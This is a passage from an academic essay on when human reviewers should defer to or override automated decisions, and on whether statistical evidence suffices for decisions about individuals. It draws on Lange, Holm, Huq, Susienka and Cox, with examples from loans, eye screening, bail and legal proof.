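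Lange raises three objections and thinks AI makes each more serious. The first is that even a superior authority may not have considered everything the user knows. Because an AI system performs so well and doesn't show its reasoning, users may assume it has already accounted for what they know. This is a real danger, but people don't always overrate algorithms. In the experiments described earlier, many participants abandoned a better model after seeing it make mistakes.

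The second is that people can become trapped by a bad authority. A human expert may hesitate, contradict herself or show an obvious bias, and others can notice. Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs and can also shape what users read and believe. A confidence score would supply only some of the missing signs.

His third objection is that someone who discards her reasons needs other reasons to replace them. A doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis and stops considering her own has a conclusion she doesn't understand. This objection seems the strongest of the three for consequential decisions, because she can't explain the diagnosis to the patient or notice when new symptoms count against it.

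Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the output is one strong reason among the user's others. In practice, he says, she should defer by default but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field for which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
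- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

He argues that this keeps experts in practice, since they have to watch for the exceptions. It also gives human oversight the purpose of finding evidence against the output, which doesn't depend on dignity or accountability, and it explains why distrust can be reasonable. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify for deference. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close, if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and doctors can question odd results.

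When none of the four exceptions applies, Lange's reviewer acts the same way as one who replaces her own reasons altogether. This is sensible, because weighing her reasons again could count them twice. If the bank's rule already includes Ana's low income, an officer who raises the estimate from 9 to 12 per cent because of that income makes the estimate less accurate. The two views differ in what the reviewer keeps looking for.

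The fourth exception is too easy to satisfy. Almost every file contains something the system didn't consider, and the less accurate bail judges made their decisions worse by reacting to such things. A missing fact should change the decision only if it is relevant and strong enough, as in a broken-leg case. The third exception usually doesn't cover a reviewer who simply disagrees after reading the same data. Such a reviewer is usually not a comparably reliable authority, because experts have often been less accurate than rules in studies since Meehl.

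### What the reviewer must have in front of her

| Position | When to defer | When to override or stop | Information she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the outcome | She knows the output is correct | She doesn't know it is correct | An independent way to check it |
| Knowledge of a probability | The known chance supports the action | Other facts change the chance enough | Error rates for similar cases, and the facts of this one |
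| Justified belief or warrant | She has good grounds to trust the system | She learns of a strong defeater | Evidence of reliability, and any warnings |
| Brown's varying standard | Her evidence is strong enough for the stakes | The stakes demand a check she hasn't made | The harm each mistake would do, and a way to check |
| Replacement | The system predicts better than she does | Not on the strength of her own reasons | The track records of both |
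| Lange's total evidence view | None of the four exceptions applies | An exception gives her a strong enough reason | The system's tested field, inputs and known faults |

If override laws required reviewers to know the outcome, they would rule out most automated predictions, since nobody knows in advance who will repay a loan. If they instead required reviewers to replace their own judgement with the output of any system proven more reliable than they are, reviewers of such systems would have nothing to do. Intermediate positions require information that an organisation can supply: tested error rates, the main inputs, known faults, and anything the affected person has to say.

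Nina knows only that Tom scored 38. Under the knowledge norm, she can't treat his unsuitability as a fact, and she can't act on a probability either, because nobody has told her what a 38 means. But she has no reason to override the score, since nothing she has seen suggests that Tom is better than other applicants with the same result. The sensible course is to leave the score out of the decision. The EU's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk recruitment systems be able to disregard the output in a particular case. Someone would then have to watch Tom's interview, so being able to disregard the score is of little use to Nina unless her employer gives her more than two minutes.

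## Is evidence about similar people enough to decide about one person?

Evidence about similar people is usually enough for a prediction, but most philosophers who write on the subject think it isn't enough to blame or punish someone. Loans and medical screening fall in between. Evidence about a person is purely statistical if it shows only how common something is in a group the person belongs to. A loan officer has this kind of evidence if all he knows about Ana is that 9 per cent of applicants with files like hers default. He can truthfully say that her risk is 9 per cent, which satisfies the knowledge norm. Ana may still object that he has learned about other borrowers and not about her.

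### The prisoner and the eyewitness

The legal scholar Charles Nesson described the standard case in 1979. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. Nobody knows which prisoner took no part. Hank was one of the hundred, so there is a 99 per cent chance that he is guilty, but most people think a court shouldn't convict him on that basis.

Now suppose an eyewitness says she saw Hank attack the guard, and witnesses like her are right 95 per cent of the time. Most people would accept a conviction, although Hank is more likely to be innocent than in the first case. A court that convicted 100 people on each kind of evidence would wrongly convict about one on the statistic and five on the testimony.

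Civil courts face the same puzzle. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a case in which a bus causes harm and an eyewitness who is about 70 per cent reliable says that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts readily accept such testimony. They are much less willing to hold the company liable if the only evidence is that it runs 70 per cent of the buses in town. But they aren't entirely consistent. In 1980 a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks.

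Martin Smith's *Against Legal Probabilism* quotes the lawyer Thomas Starkie, who objected in 1824 that if a probability short of certainty were enough to convict, courts would sacrifice an innocent person to punish the rest. In the prison case, the evidence against all 100 men is identical, so a court that convicts Hank should convict all 100, knowing that one is innocent. But a court that relies on 95 per cent reliable witnesses also convicts innocent people, and more of them. Starkie's objection therefore can't explain why relying on the witness seems acceptable.

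### Sensitivity, safety and normic support

Enoch and his co-authors attribute the difference to sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If Hank had stood aside, the witness would probably not have named him, but the statistic would have been the same or nearly the same.

The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers safety. Evidence for a claim is safe if the claim could not easily have been false given that evidence. Hank could easily have been the one man of the 100 who stood aside, so the statistical evidence against him isn't safe. But a witness who saw the attack from a distance in poor light could also easily have been wrong, so it isn't obvious that ordinary testimony passes this test. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend sensitivity against Pardo's criticisms and doubt that safety has the value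 he gives it.

Smith's own account uses what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the evidence being true and the claim false would need more explanation than both being true. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, and a friend who looks at it also believes that it is blue. If the screen is actually green, the owner was just unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyes or the light. In the same way, a false identification of Hank would need an explanation, such as a grudge or a man who looked like him. Hank being the innocent prisoner would need no explanation, because one of the prisoners had to be innocent.

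This account may exclude too much evidence. Police sometimes find a suspect only by running crime-scene DNA through a database, which is called a cold hit. Smith has argued that a cold hit alone lacks normic support. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, replies that if this is right, virtually no other trial evidence has it either. Smith, in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, responds by working out what the account implies for DNA, fingerprints and eyewitnesses. The dispute matters for automated decisions because if fingerprints also lack normic support, its absence would be a poor reason to single out credit scores.

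### Why a court might care

Even if sensitivity explains people's reactions, a court still needs a reason to care about it. Enoch and his co-authors suggest deterrence as one reason. Suppose witnesses identify 95 per cent of the prisoners who join an attack and mistakenly identify 5 per cent of those who don't. Joining then raises a prisoner's chance of conviction by 90 percentage points. If the court instead convicts everyone who was in the yard, joining doesn't change his chance of conviction, so the law gives him no reason to stand aside.

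In *A Right to a Human Decision*, a 2020 law review article, Aziz Huq accepts this point but thinks it applies only when a decision-maker is establishing past conduct to deter it. Governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. He also notes that deterrence is the state's interest, so it's unclear why the individual should be the one to complain when it is lost. The deterrence argument has even less force against Ana's bank, which isn't punishing her for anything. A credit score may improve incentives, because people who know that lenders record missed payments have a reason to pay on time.

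### Holm's argument

In a 2023 article in *Synthese*, the philosopher Sune Holm argues from four premises that the problem with convicting Hank extends to loans, medical care and other resources.

1. If a person should get a resource because she has some property, that property is what makes her merit it.
2. Whoever allocates the resource must be justified in believing that she has the property.
3. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify that belief.
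4. A decision-maker who has only an algorithm's statistical evidence therefore can't meet the requirement.
5. So nobody should allocate resources on such evidence alone.

Holm supports the first premise with the example of a bank that lends to people who have full-time jobs. A clerk has used employment records to mark the eligible applicants, but the computer breaks before the bank pays out. The bank now has to predict who has a job from education and demographic data, which it can do with 95 per cent accuracy. The bank's evidence has changed, but an applicant still merits the loan because she has a job, not because she probably has one.

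For the second premise, Holm draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak's work on blame. Suppose you return to a seminar room to find your phone stolen. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The odds are ten to one that Jake took it, a probability of about 91 per cent, but he could fairly protest that you know nothing about him except that he is a man. You also wouldn't blame him 91 per cent as much as you would if you were certain. How much you blame a thief depends on how bad the theft was, so you first have to settle whether he did it. Holm thinks allocation works the same way, in that a decision-maker first settles whether the applicant has the relevant property and then decides what she should get.

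Holm defends the third premise against the objection that a belief is justified whenever it is probable enough. He replies that this would justify believing that Hank is guilty, and also that your ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose. He doesn't choose between sensitivity, safety and normic support, because all three lead to the same conclusion about the prison case. He also mentions the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson's suggestion that some evidence makes people aware that they could be wrong. For example, a juror can't understand the 99 per cent figure without noticing that Hank might be the one man in a hundred who is innocent.

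### A loan and an eye examination

In lending, the second premise of Holm's argument is the weakest. A bank that lends to 1,000 people, each with a 5 per cent risk of default, expects about 50 defaults and sets its interest rate to cover the loss, so it doesn't need to determine which borrowers will repay. Under Holm's rule, a decision-maker should allocate a resource if and only if he is justified in believing that the person merits it. A lender with only statistics isn't justified in believing this of anyone, so under the rule he should refuse all 1,000. Holm clearly wants to protect people who are wrongly refused, but the rule as he states it counts against approvals more than refusals and wouldn't help Ana.

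Holm's medical example involves diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if untreated. A country has too few eye specialists, so local clinics use a program to score images of patients' retinas. The program is as accurate as human experts. A patient named Harry scores 2 out of 10, which means two in ten patients with images like his have the disease. The program classifies him as healthy, and the clinic tells him to come back in 12 months. According to Holm, the clinic isn't justified in believing that Harry is healthy.

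But an image of Harry's retina is evidence about his own eyes. The disease damages the retina, so if he had it, the image would probably have looked different, at least in an advanced case. By the sensitivity test, the image is more like the eyewitness than the statistic about the yard. A credit file is harder to classify. Ana's future default can't have caused her past payment record, though the same money troubles could cause both. Holm treats all these programs alike because each compares a person with others who have similar features, but the programs differ in how those features are connected with the outcome.

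Harry's clinic could also help him using the evidence it already has. If a missed case does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary examination, a specialist should see anyone whose risk is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Harry's risk is 20 per cent, so the clinic can send him to a specialist because he may be ill, without believing that he is. The clinic may not have enough specialists to do that, but a human reading the same image would face the same shortage.

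Holm concedes that his argument seems to rule out automated eye screening, which he finds hard to accept. He therefore treats the lack of proper evidence as one reason against automation, and accuracy, fairness or efficiency can outweigh that reason. An agency that automates screening should say openly why the benefits justify it. This demand is reasonable but much weaker than a right to a human decision.

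### A court that knows more or a court that errs less

Enoch and his co-authors give the most forceful reply to such arguments. They ask us to suppose that our children must live under one of two systems of criminal courts. In System A, a court convicts only when it knows that the accused is guilty, or has evidence that passes some other philosophical test. System B relies on less respectable evidence but is less likely to convict an innocent person. Enoch and his co-authors would choose B, and they expect others to do so too.

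It's hard to see how a parent could choose A. A child wrongly convicted there could take comfort that the court had used the right sort of evidence, but more children would be wrongly convicted. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by Enoch and co-authors, criticizes valuing a court's knowledge for its own sake as "knowledge-fetishism". *Statistical Evidence* (2022) similarly denies that reasons unrelated to accuracy lead straightforwardly to the conclusion that statistics can't establish legal responsibility.

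The choice leaves out deterrence. If B's evidence is insensitive, it may deter less crime, and a parent would want to know how many more people would be attacked under B. Enoch and his co-authors can include this harm, because it concerns what happens to people, not the philosophical quality of the evidence.

They also allow that the type of evidence might matter indirectly, for example because a guilty verdict expresses blame and blame requires more than a probability. Holm says his argument is of this indirect kind. On his view, an allocation expresses a judgement about what someone merits, so a legitimate procedure has to establish the facts instead of acting on probabilities. That is plausible for a murder verdict. But a bank that refuses Ana because of a 9 per cent risk needn't be judging her character, and a clinic doesn't condemn Harry by asking him to come back next year.

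### Does a human reviewer have better evidence?

Suppose the bank accepts Holm's argument and gives Ana's file to a loan officer, who sees the same income, debts, payment history and years in business that the program used. If he thinks she is a bad risk, it is because people like her have defaulted before, in his experience or someone else's. This is also evidence about a group, so Holm's argument counts against him as much as it does against the program. His group is smaller and less clearly defined than the program's, and he probably can't say how often its members default.

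A developer can give a program detailed facts about one person, and a human can rely on stereotypes. But as Huq points out, people who object to machine "profiling" tend to assume that a human has evidence about the individual while a machine has evidence only about a population.

The court relies on the fact that the eyewitness saw Hank. It uses the 95 per cent figure, which is a frequency among witnesses, only to decide how far to trust her, so the figure doesn't make her evidence statistical in the way the loan officer's is. The loan officer has seen nothing comparable. He could get evidence about Ana herself by asking for the receipt that proves she repaid her debt. Her delivery contract is also evidence about her, but since she hasn't yet had the chance to repay the new loan, he must still rely on how borrowers with such contracts usually behave to conclude that she will.

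A reviewer can get better evidence about past facts than about future ones. For example, a reviewer can check the shift roster to find out why a warehouse worker's average was low, but can't predict how fast he will work next year without generalising. This supports a duty to collect facts about the person before deciding, but not an override requirement that a reviewer can meet by rereading the program's data.

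Christine Susienka (2026) goes further in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objecting to being judged by her zip code or her parents' actions and claiming that we can learn nothing from probability about any individual case. That last claim is too strong. A doctor who knows that 17 per cent of patients with Walter's pneumonia score die has a good reason to admit him, even if the figure comes from other patients and Walter feels that his case is unusual. Susienka's main argument for having humans decide doesn't depend on this claim, because it applies even if the machine always reaches the same conclusion as human experts.

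### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq examines whether anything could justify a general right to a human decision, with Article 22 of the GDPR as his main example. He focuses on state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail. Since people design every system and choose its data, he takes the right to mean that a person must be involved after the machine has classified someone. He considers accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the way the state reaches its decision, and effects on society, and concludes that none justifies a general right.

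He also worries about the harm that preferring human decisions can cause. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes. People made the decisions instead, and they found defective pipes far less often.

He also gives the example of federal sentencing in the United States. Judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities rose too. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, and differences between judges aren't always errors. But the example shows that two similar defendants may get different sentences because different judges heard their cases, a risk that average accuracy can hide.

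### A hearing

Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case seems to be a simple argument for letting people speak to a human.

Huq replies that a right to review would also attract people the system had correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of the 50 ask for a review, and so do 160 of the others. If the reviewer believes 90 per cent of the true stories and 25 per cent of the false ones, she corrects 36 mistakes and makes 40 new ones. If she can demand documents, and only 5 per cent of the false stories then succeed, she still corrects 36 mistakes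 but makes only eight. A hearing is therefore most useful when the person can offer something the reviewer can check, such as Ana's receipt. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval may want hearings even if they create more mistakes than they correct.

Huq adds that if the same kind of fact is missing from many files, the agency should improve the data instead of waiting for individuals to complain. That is right, but the improvement may take a year, and Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime. Huq also says that a mistaken decision isn't by itself a legal or moral wrong, since even criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions. But those courts still consider a defendant's alibi, even if their average error rate is acceptable.

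People may also value a hearing even when it can't change the outcome. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more willing to obey officials who have listened to them, though later work has challenged the evidence. Huq doubts that this justifies a right. A welfare applicant who has to explain her failings to a powerful stranger, quickly and perhaps in public, may find this more humiliating than filling in a form. Some users of an automated therapy program said it was easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener may fade as people get used to machines.

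The value of a hearing is a reason for review by someone who listens to the affected person and can act on what she says, before the decision or soon after it. An employee who confirms refusals from a queue doesn't provide a hearing. If a hearing is valuable only for the facts it produces, a program could collect them, and a human reviewer would be needed mainly to check the doubtful ones.

### Reasons that a person can contest

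Someone who has lost a benefit may want reasons that she can dispute. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira argues that an important difference between relying on people and relying on algorithms is that we can, at least in principle, discuss a decision with the person who made it, but not with a program whose workings nobody can follow. He still doesn't think it is automatically wrong to rely on such a program. A child avoids burns by obeying her parents before she understands what a hot stove does, and most patients follow medical advice that they couldn't assess without years of training. Ferreira would judge these arrangements by whether they achieve their purpose.

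His argument applies better to Ana's bank than to Ana. A patient who follows her doctor's advice shares the doctor's aim of making her well, but Ana doesn't share the bank's aim of avoiding bad loans to people like her. If she can't contest the reasons, the bank's good overall results won't help her show that it has made a mistake.

Huq thinks human decisions offer less of an advantage here than people assume. Officials make many decisions without giving reasons, and the Supreme Court usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case. The designers of a program also had reasons for choosing its data and its target, although they made those choices long before any particular case.

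Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, gives a different reason to doubt human explanations. Supporters of human decision-makers often want what she calls an aligned explanation, where the stated justification matches how the decision-maker actually reached the result. But judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, even when they know all the facts. Cox calls this normative uncertainty and argues that a judge who responds to it rationally will often not give an aligned explanation.

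Suppose a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that the right principle slightly favours a landlord, and 40 per cent likely that it makes the eviction a grave injustice. She may sensibly rule for the tenant, because wrongly evicting him would be much worse than wrongly letting him stay. In her written opinion, she will probably defend the tenant's principle as correct and not mention the odds, so the tenant and landlord will get a justification for the ruling without learning how she reached it.

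The landlord can still appeal against the reasons she gave, even if they are incomplete. A demand for contestable reasons is therefore easier to meet than one for aligned reasons. It supports review on request, with an explanation specific enough to dispute and a reviewer who must answer the objection and can change the result. A program could write the explanation, and a second program could even handle the appeal, as long as it could respond to a new argument and not just repeat the calculation.

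### Responsibility

Susienka argues that a decision about someone's liberty or health should come from a person who takes responsibility for it. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. A judge who sentences someone to life in prison should understand what the sentence means for that defendant, endorse it as her own judgement, and feel its seriousness. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and she thinks an AI system can't do it because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A defendant sentenced by an AI system would therefore be denied this respect, even if the sentence were the same one a judge would have chosen.

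She also thinks people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. If judges and citizens stop confronting what their laws do to particular people, they may stop asking whether the laws are right. Huq considers a similar benefit, that human decision-makers keep the law open to revision. He replies that legislatures or other bodies can do this without giving each individual a right.

Susienka's argument is strongest where a relationship already exists. A doctor has duties to her patient and a judge to the defendant, but a loan officer who has never met Ana has no comparable role in her life. The argument also depends on how officials actually work. An official with two minutes for each file can't bear much of the moral weight of a decision, and the applicant can't tell whether he bore any.

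This reason is the most demanding of the four for an organisation, because it supports having a person decide while the system only advises. Susienka doubts that the power to override is enough, since she expects reviewers to use it rarely and to feel less responsible for decisions they only approve. She leaves the choice of which cases deserve protection to public debate, and accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine. She cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but he rejects such a right in his article.

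### Mercy

Someone may also want a human decision-maker because the correct decision would be too harsh. Suppose a program correctly finds that a widow owes 900 euros in overpaid benefits, which she failed to report in the month her husband died. An official could cancel the debt without disputing that she owes it.

Huq thinks mercy is a poor foundation for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. He is right that the widow can't demand mercy, but she could reasonably demand that somebody read her request and have the power to grant it. This supports giving an official the power to set aside a correct output after the decision, which is different from the power to correct mistakes. An auditor who counted the official's decisions as errors would misunderstand their purpose, so the agency should record them separately. It should also check whether the official shows mercy mostly to people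 who resemble him.

Mercy has little to do with confirming predictions. An officer who lends to Ana because he feels sorry for her may leave her with a debt she can't repay.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a different right, to a well-calibrated machine decision. The system's predicted percentages should match the results, and it should also avoid relying on flawed training data, meet its industry's normal performance standards, and comply with requirements of due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details for later work. The right would lead to audits and tests of whole systems, so it supports having a supervisor who can correct or stop the system rather than a reviewer for every case.

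An audit wouldn't reopen the bank's decision to refuse Ana, but the bank could still correct her record and rerun the rule. Huq's proposal therefore fits well with a right to have mistakes corrected, but it conflicts with a right to have a person reconsider the prediction itself.

Cox's deeper objection is that arguments for a "better" decision rely on the assumption that somebody knows what better means, or that the designers can just pick an objective. If the designers are uncertain about the right objective, picking one in advance may stop the system from giving any weight to the possibility that the objective is wrong, however serious the consequences. A bank can test whether applicants like Ana default 9 per cent of the time, but it can't test in the same way how much a default matters compared with a lost livelihood. Having a human loan officer doesn't resolve that uncertainty, though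 he may notice a case in which the bank's objective leads to a result its designers would not have wanted.

Huq himself says that machines aren't suitable for decisions with an ethical component, and he thinks many of the questions that courts decide have one. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases. They therefore disagree about fewer cases than it first appears, but bail is one of them. Huq treats bail as a prediction, which a good program may make more accurately than a judge. On Susienka's argument, a judge should decide whether someone loses his liberty, even if the program is just as accurate.
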